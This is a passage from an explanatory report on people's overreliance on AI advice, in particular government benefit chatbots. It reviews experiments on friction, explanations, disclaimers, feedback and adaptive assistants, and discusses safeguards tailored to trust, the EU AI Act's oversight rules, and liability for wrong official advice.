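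Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether friction reduces overreliance on AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. Taken together, these three kinds of friction reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

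Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested answering first on its own and found the opposite. In their experiment, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for each student, and four of the predictions were wrong. About half of the participants had to answer before they saw the prediction. This multiplied the odds that their final answer would agree with a wrong prediction by about 1.6. If 40% of people would otherwise have agreed with a wrong prediction, about 51% would do so after answering first.

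Overall agreement with the AI rose only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, so answering first does not seem to have reduced underreliance much either. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to a second opinion. The experiment included only four wrong predictions, too few to show that answering first does harm in general, and "agreement" also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. But a safeguard that can fail this badly in a fairly realistic task is not dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites another failure, in which three kinds of friction did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

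Forming your own answer first is still common advice. Steven Shaw, who ran the puzzle experiments on cognitive surrender with Gideon Nave, recommends it in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, but to people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking. It might well do that even if it doesn't help them catch errors.

### Explanations

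An explanation gives the user something to check. If the chatbot tells Maria why she doesn't need to report her earnings, she may see that the reason is wrong. But checking every explanation takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Half the participants in the student support experiment saw the three facts about each student that best supported the AI's prediction. These explanations had no significant effect on overreliance or on overall agreement. They raised reported trust in the AI, but only among participants who had answered first.

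Whether an explanation helps may depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. An explanation that quotes the sentence about small earnings from the official rules would meet that condition, because Maria could compare it with the rules in a minute. A fluent paragraph about reporting duties in general would not give her an easy way to check the answer.

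### Instructions to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University in Germany, tested whether telling people to be careful makes them better at using advice. In four small experiments, 131 people sorted images into two categories, such as real and AI-generated, once alone and once with simulated AI advice. Everyone read that the AI was good but sometimes wrong. Some also read that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors and that they should remain cautious.

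The researchers measured how much the advice changed people's ability to tell the two categories apart, in standard deviations.

| | Standard instructions | Instructions to stay sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from right advice | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Loss from wrong advice | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Sceptical instructions clearly reduced the benefit of right advice, though not by much. They reduced the harm from wrong advice even less, and that reduction could have been due to chance. Only one of the four experiments showed the overall improvement the researchers had expected. Both groups knew the AI could make mistakes, so the contrast between them was mild, and a blunter warning might have had a larger effect in either direction.

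### Disclaimers and stated uncertainty

A warning may work better if it stays on the screen. The designers of GOV.UK Chat moved theirs into the chat itself for a similar reason. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a persistent disclaimer with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice written by GPT-4o, which was right or wrong at random, and answered again.

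Some participants saw plain advice. Others saw advice with a disclaimer, advice that highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it. The three changes reduced overreliance, but people also followed less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to follow the right advice and reject the wrong, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people like the advice less. Leaving out the answer made people better at keeping their own right answers, but they took much longer.

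In this experiment, participants' confidence generally rose more after they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice than after they had made the right one. If real users behave the same way, those misled by a service can't be expected to feel unsure and check its advice.

Telling people a system's average accuracy is even less useful, because it doesn't help them pick out the wrong answers. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested barely changed how often people switched to its answer.

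### Payment and immediate feedback

With feedback, people learn which advice was wrong while they still remember why they accepted it, and payment gives them a reason to care. Shaw and Nave gave both to 238 of the 450 participants in their last experiment. The table shows what people did after opening the chat. The values in the last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to the rates above them.

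| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Threshold (*c*) | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Overreliance and underreliance both fell. Participants became much better at telling right advice from wrong and only a little more suspicious of advice in general. A good intervention should do this, though participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

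Part of the improvement did not depend on AI. On a puzzle that everyone attempted without the assistant, participants with payment and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. The first group may have tried harder, or feedback may have taught them that the tempting answer in these puzzles is usually wrong, a lesson that would not help Maria with the rules on earnings.

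Feedback probably mattered more than money. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus without feedback, and it made no meaningful difference. Jones and colleagues gave psychology students feedback without paying them for accuracy, and the results show a risk that the puzzle experiment could not. In their third experiment, 420 students discussed four questions with a chatbot or received bare hints from it. The last question was one they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer to that question, regardless of what it had done before. The table shows how many of the students who talked with it gave up their right answer.

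| | Chatbot right on the first four questions | Chatbot wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Feedback | 67% | 21% |

Feedback protected students from a chatbot that had always been wrong, but it made them more likely to follow the first mistake of one that had always been right. This was reasonable, because four right answers in a row are a good reason to believe the fifth. An official chatbot that is right 90% of the time is closer to the chatbot that had always been right (the left column of the table). Shaw and Nave's assistant, by contrast, was wrong about half the time, so their participants got frequent reminders to check.

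A benefit office could rarely give such feedback anyway, because nobody knows at the time that Maria's answer is wrong.

### Practice with the system's errors

Training could show people a system's mistakes before they depend on it, so that they learn how often it fails and on what. *Interacting with fallible AI* included something close to this, with advice that was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. By the end of the low-accuracy period, participants trusted the AI less and distrusted it more. But after accuracy recovered, they performed no better than they had before it fell. They still benefited from good advice but had not become better at dealing with bad advice.

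People may need to know which of a chatbot's answers were wrong before they rely on it less. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which gave students feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of them on a last question they were unsure about, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%.

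Pointing out every mistake could also cause algorithm aversion, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. A course would therefore have to teach people which kinds of answers to doubt. None of these experiments tested such a course, and the comparison between West Point cadets and the public was not a randomized trial. Buçinca and colleagues report that steps taken at the moment of decision improve doctors' diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias does, which gives some reason for caution about such a course.

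### An assistant that adapts to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) proposed that an assistant should behave differently when a user trusts it very much or very little. They recruited graduates to answer school science questions and doctors to choose between possible diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's prediction and stated confidence, answered again, and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI's help with the task from 0 to 10.

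Srinivasan and Thomason sorted cases of disagreement between the person and the AI by the person's latest trust rating. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the levels of trust, the correlation between trust and overreliance was between 0.50 and 0.78, depending on the task and the version of the AI. For underreliance it was between −0.74 and −0.90.

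The AI's recent record did not justify such large swings, because the researchers drew its errors at random and a run of correct predictions did not make the next one more likely to be correct. The AI's stated confidence was a better guide, and in one version it matched the AI's real accuracy. Even so, when the AI disagreed with people in one group that used this version for the science questions, they accepted about 35% of its wrong predictions and rejected about 41% of its right ones.

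The adaptive assistant added a short argument for its prediction when the user's trust was 4 or lower, and a reason the prediction might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. The supporting arguments reduced underreliance at low trust by 13–31%, and the counterarguments reduced overreliance at high trust by 10–23%. The sum of the two error rates also fell in both cases, so an increase in the other kind of error did not cancel out either improvement. Showing the same explanations all the time generally worked less well and sometimes did harm. Making high-trust users wait ten seconds before answering also reduced overreliance, but a message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect on low-trust users.

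In a final test on the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1. They assigned 30 people to an ordinary version and 30 to an adaptive one.

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

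These are large improvements, but they come from few people. Someone who trusts the AI throughout contributes many high-trust cases, while others may contribute none. When the researchers calculated results per person and left out anyone with fewer than three relevant cases, most of the high-trust and low-trust groups had fewer than ten people. The intervention can also change who is in a group. If a counterargument lowers a user's trust from 9 to 8, that user's next decision no longer counts as a high-trust case.

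A real assistant would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the AI's recent accuracy and similar clues, but their estimates often missed the moments of very high and very low trust, so for now the assistant would have to keep asking the user.

### Trust of the moment and institutional trust

In this experiment, trust means a user's current opinion of one system, which can change within minutes. Someone may have trusted a benefit office for twenty years and still give its chatbot a low trust rating after two mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason adapted their assistant to this changing opinion partly because earlier studies had found that a general propensity to trust does not predict reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, list a disposition to trust among the factors that can influence reliance. Either way, the experiment is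 not evidence that people with more institutional trust overrely more.

Its correlations also look stronger than the link between one person's trust and that person's next decision, because they compare the averages of whole groups of decisions. Averaging removes most of the differences between people and between questions, which are what make a single decision hard to predict. The doctors' figures show how much this matters. With only two groups, high trust and lower trust, the correlation between the group averages would be exactly 1, however small the gap between them. For single decisions, if half of the wrong diagnoses came at moments of high trust, the correlation would be

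$$r = \frac{(0.26 - 0.08) \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83}} \approx 0.24$$

where 0.17 is the overall share of wrong diagnoses that doctors accepted. Spillner and colleagues, who compared individuals, found a similar figure. The correlation between people's reported trust in the AI and how often they switched to its prediction was 0.25. They asked about trust after the task, so even this may partly reflect how the task had gone.

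### Whether the effects depend on prior trust

Few of the researchers compared the effects of their interventions between different kinds of people, and none reports a comparison by trust measured beforehand.

| Trial | Closest comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition | Friction helped people who enjoy thinking more |
| Spillner and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge of the subject | No significant difference in overreliance |
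| *Interacting with fallible AI* | Trust during the task | Linked to reliance, but not compared between instructions |
| Shaw and Nave | Frequent and rare users of the chat | No significant difference in the benefit of payment and feedback |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Trust of the moment | Decided who received the intervention |

Shaw and Nave's comparison of frequent and rare users of the chat is the most suggestive, because the frequent users trusted AI more. But the estimate was so imprecise that payment and feedback could have worked much better for either group than for the other. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether trust in AI changed the effect of time pressure and found no sign that it did.

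The failed trial on psychiatric risk is consistent with the result for need for cognition, since friction did especially little there for people who enjoy thinking less. In Shaw and Nave's data, frequent users of the chat scored lower on need for cognition. Friction could therefore be least effective for the people who rely most on AI. It is unknown whether the same is true of people who trust their institutions.

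A large average effect isn't enough to answer that question. Suppose half of the users trust the benefit office, and two interventions reduce the share of wrong advice that users follow.

| | People who trust the office | People who distrust it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | −5 points | −25 points | −15 points |
| Intervention B | −10 points | −10 points | −10 points |

Intervention A has the larger average effect, but people who trust the office gain twice as much from B as from A. If a researcher published only the averages in the last column, the office would choose A, which is the worse option for those people.

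Whether an intervention helps trusting users more can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose it halves the odds of following wrong advice for everyone. If trusting users follow wrong advice 50% of the time and distrustful users 30%, those rates fall to 33% and about 18%. The reduction is 17 percentage points for trusting users and 12 for distrustful users, although the odds ratio is the same. For a public service, the percentage-point reduction is usually more important because it shows how many errors the intervention prevented.

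As with labels, a test for a difference between groups needs a large sample, because the researcher has to compare two effects, each with its own sampling error. Suppose half of the participants have high trust, half of each group receives the intervention, and each person sees one piece of wrong advice. If people follow it with probability $p$, the number of participants needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ between the two effects with 80% power is about

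$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)\,(1.96 + 0.842)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $p = 0.4$, this gives a required sample of about 3,000 people to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and about 12,000 to detect 5 points. If one person's answers correlate with each other at 0.3, giving each person six pieces of wrong advice would reduce the 12,000 to about 5,000. Under the same assumptions, an experiment the size of Shaw and Nave's, with 450 people, could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

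Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured institutional trust in an earlier survey, as Beck and colleagues did with attitudes to AI, and then invited only the most and least trusting thirds. These two groups would differ more in trust than the two halves of the whole sample. If the effect of the intervention changes steadily with trust, this would reduce the number of participants from 5,000 to about 2,700, though about 4,000 people would have to answer the survey first.

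## Whether high-trust populations need different safeguards

Nobody has shown that friction or training works better for people who trust their institutions. Governments are launching chatbots anyway, and have to decide how much checking to ask of users. They could tailor safeguards to countries, giving Danes an extra confirmation step but not Romanians. They could also tailor them to individuals, so that a benefit office's chatbot would slow down only the users who have high trust in institutions.

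### Reasons to tailor safeguards to trust

Suppose benefit offices in two countries run the same chatbot, which gets 100 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Users accept 80 of those wrong answers without checking in the country where most people trust the office, and 50 in the country where most people distrust it. The chatbot then misleads 60% more people in the high-trust country, and the office there would have to cut the error rate from 10% to about 6% to mislead as few people as the other. Some testers of GOV.UK Chat showed similar trust, dismissing the risk of mistakes because of the GOV.UK brand.

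The gap is probably smaller than 30 points. Rough estimates so far put the correlation between institutional trust and following wrong advice at 0.09 to 0.16, which implies a gap of 9 to 16 points between the more and less trusting halves of a population.

A trusted institution also has more trust to lose. The OECD found that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed, sometimes partly because of earlier failures. If a wrong answer from the chatbot puts Maria in debt, she may stop believing its correct answers too, and perhaps the office's letters. This is a good reason to prevent errors, but adding friction is only one way to do that.

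### Reasons not to

A country's trust score is a poor guide to the attitudes of individuals. The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries are not more optimistic. Even in Denmark, only 59% of people tend to trust the government, so stricter safeguards designed for trusting Danes would also apply to the other 41%. The 31% of Romanians who trust their government would get less protection than Danes with the same attitude.

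To tailor safeguards to individuals, the office would have to find out whom each person trusts. If a claimant has to say whether she trusts the government before she can ask about her rent, she may reasonably fear that her answer will affect her claim, and she may lie. Her answer could also reveal her political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Srinivasan and Thomason found that guessing trust from behaviour is unreliable too. People may also resent getting a slower service only because they trust the state.

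Friction can also make people reject correct help. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount good output. Someone like Jonas, who already doubts the office, might take an extra warning as a reason to ignore the answer. This is a reason not to add friction for everyone, and to tailor it instead if the office could reliably tell trusting people like Maria from doubtful ones like Jonas.

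### What a friction step costs

Suppose a friction step cuts the acceptance of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and of right advice by 5. If the AI is right with probability $p$, and every rejected right answer leads to an error, the step lowers the total number of errors only if

$$0.15(1-p) > 0.05p, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < 0.75$$

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, 900 of every 1,000 answers are right and 100 are wrong. The safeguard stops people from accepting 15 of the wrong answers but makes them reject 45 of the right ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a question about debt, but it almost certainly isn't for a question about opening hours.

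The result changes if the first effect is larger among trusting users. Suppose half of all users trust the office, and the step cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 25 points among them and 5 points among the rest.

| | Cut in wrong advice accepted | Cut in right advice accepted | Fewer errors if AI accuracy is below | Cost ratio needed at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 25 points | 5 points | 83% | 1.8 |
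| Distrustful users | 5 points | 5 points | 50% | 9 |
| Everyone | 15 points | 5 points | 75% | 3 |

If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, friction helps trusting users and harms the others. With the harm from rejecting one right answer counted as one unit, friction for everyone prevents a net 15 units of harm per 1,000 questions ($15 \times 4 - 45$). Friction for trusting users alone prevents 27.5, nearly twice as much.

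But this assumes that trust identifies exactly who benefits. Suppose the 25-point effect occurs in people who rarely check answers, and the office tries to find them by asking about trust in institutions. If trust and rare checking had a correlation of 0.16, only 58% of the people it picked would be rare checkers. Giving the friction step only to the people picked would then save about 11 units, less than giving it to everyone. Selecting people by trust would be the best choice only if the cost ratio were between about 2.7 and 3.4. Below that range, it would be better to leave out the step, and above it, to give it to everyone.

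### Fitting safeguards to stakes, errors and checking

An office can choose its safeguards without knowing whom its users trust. It can check a sample of the chatbot's answers on each topic to see how often they are wrong, and estimate how much a mistake would harm the user. The next table applies the same friction step (15 and 5 points) to three kinds of question, using invented figures.

| Question | Accuracy | Cost ratio needed | Office's estimate of the ratio | Add friction? |
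|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the office open? | 99% | 33 | 1 | No |
| How do I report a new address? | 95% | 6.3 | 3 | No |
| Do small earnings count? | 80% | 1.3 | 10 | Yes |

Maria and Jonas would both get the extra step when asking about their earnings, but not when asking about opening hours.

The office can also observe how people check. If most users already open the official rules before they leave a page about earnings, friction has little left to prevent. If few do, the chatbot could ask them to confirm the relevant sentence. Any effect of trust on checking would show up in these counts, and the office could keep them as totals, without a record of who clicked what. (Opening a page is not the same as reading it, so the counts would overstate how carefully people check.)

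The office would still need to run its own trial to replace the 15 and the 5 with real figures. Published results conflict even on whether making people answer before they see the AI's advice reduces overreliance.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

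Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to benefit decisions and the other sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Older systems are mostly exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

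The Omnibus kept the wording of Article 14 but softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers now have to support their staff in learning about AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 covers overseers, such as a caseworker who reviews a recommendation about Maria's claim, but not Maria herself when she reads a chatbot's answer at home. A chatbot that only explains the rules is probably not high-risk anyway. Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Maria could have known this and still not realized that the answer about her earnings was wrong.

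Awareness may not help caseworkers much either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning professionals that a system could lead them to discriminate did not change how often they followed it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law places the awareness duty only on providers, although deployers control workload, training and time pressure, which also cause automation bias. They think courts could read a similar duty for deployers into another article. They also fear that providers will try to meet their duty by simply adding a notice to the instructions.

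A requirement that officials be aware of a bias would also be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that an official was unaware of the bias, and a single wrong decision rarely proves that, since the official might have made the same mistake without AI advice. In some cases, such as judging whether a selection was fair, people may not even agree on which decision was right.

Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act names only one bias. They interpret this as a decision to be more tolerant of officials who wrongly reject an AI's advice than of those who wrongly accept it. In the friction example, this would mean assuming for every use that wrongly accepting advice does much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. That is reasonable when the AI recommends stopping someone's benefit, but less so when it recommends leniency. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a brief for the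 German economic research institute ZEW, cites a study of American judges who often overruled an algorithm. Had they followed it, they would have jailed considerably fewer people with no loss of public safety.

### Green's critique and the replies

Green argues that human oversight can make things worse, because many policies permit an algorithm only if a person oversees it. In Washington State, for example, agencies may use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if people meaningfully review those decisions. An agency can therefore make a controversial system lawful by adding an official who approves its output. If the official can't catch the errors, the system is as faulty as before but now looks safe. This might be especially dangerous in high-trust countries, where people may accept the assurance that "a human decides" without asking what that person can see.

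Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green thinks governments should not use a system that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human overseer.

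Green and Walter both want evidence that human oversight works before an agency relies on it. Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon oversight, but Green explicitly rejects leaving decisions to algorithms alone, so their positions are closer than Walter suggests. Walter argues that oversight has value, and cites a study in which officials handling real cases overruled many of an algorithm's erroneous recommendations. Walter would still require a test for every high-risk use. The simplest test would compare the results of human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

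What should happen after a failed test is less clear. Walter's brief proposes limiting or prohibiting human oversight where it does not prevent harm, which could leave the algorithm to decide alone. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter instead argues that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The second position is much closer to Green's and seems better for benefit claims, where a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home.

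In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend oversight on other grounds. They accept that it does not cure AI's flaws, but argue that it gives the public someone to hold responsible and lets an official consider individual circumstances. If Jonas missed a deadline because he was in hospital, a caseworker can make an exception even if she is bad at spotting the system's errors. The argument about circumstances seems stronger than the one about responsibility, because Green worries that agencies will blame front-line staff for a bad algorithm. Corrêa and colleagues describe these overseers as the last and weakest link, and conclude that deployers should test the oversight tasks before assigning them.

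The main objection to testing is its cost. Laux and Ruschemeier say that it could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it everywhere. They suggest that technical standards could refer to the latest research or include a checklist of causes and remedies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

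A large office may be able to afford a basic test. The office could slip practice cases with known errors in the system's recommendations into caseworkers' queues and count how many errors they catch. Estimating the share caught to within five percentage points would take about 385 such cases, and more than that if a few caseworkers handled most of them. The office would also need practice cases with correct recommendations, to see how often staff overrule the system needlessly. If officials in a high-trust country check recommendations less, they will catch fewer of the errors, so the office could detect the problem without a national trust score.

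### Duties of the body that gives the advice

Friction makes Maria responsible for catching the office's mistakes. The office can find them more easily, because it can check thousands of answers while she sees two or three.

One duty could be to publish error rates by topic and severity, so that parliaments, auditors and journalists can judge whether a service is good enough for what people use it for. An average, such as GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy, doesn't show whether the errors concern opening hours or debts. The office could also publish how often users in trials accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, because two chatbots with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm.

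People also need a way to put things right after an error. The OECD calls for clear accountability, means of redress and continuous monitoring of government AI, and recommends keeping other ways to reach a service. At the benefit office, this could mean giving Maria a copy of the conversation and a phone number for someone with the power to correct her record. One advantage of a chatbot over telephone advice is that once the office discovers a wrong answer, it can search the logs for everyone else who received it and warn those who were signed in.

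EU data protection law may help people whose cases officials decide with an algorithm. It gives them a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach data protection law. A claimant might use the same reasoning to challenge a system like the Polish profiling algorithm, whose results caseworkers rarely changed.

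Liability for wrong official advice is much less certain. Charles Richmond, a former US Navy welder, asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an outdated rule, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay him, because an official's mistake cannot authorise spending that the law does not allow. Private companies may have less protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares.

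The rules can differ even between two benefits in one country. In Britain, an authority that overpays housing benefit through its own error usually cannot recover the money if the claimant could not reasonably have noticed the overpayment. The government can recover overpayments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, even when it made the mistake.

If the office isn't liable, it has little financial reason to add steps that slow users down. It saves the cost of a phone call whenever someone accepts the chatbot's answer, while the user pays if the answer is wrong. If the office had to cancel debts that its own advice caused, it would pay for both the phone calls and the wrong answers. It might respond by making the chatbot vague or having it refuse difficult questions, which would deprive people of correct help. Limiting the rule to clear answers that appear in the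 logs, and that the user had no good reason to doubt, would reduce the office's costs but not remove the temptation to make the chatbot less helpful.

Such a rule would give more protection to people who relied more on the advice, without anyone having to ask them whether they trust the government. If trusting users do accept more wrong answers, they would benefit most.
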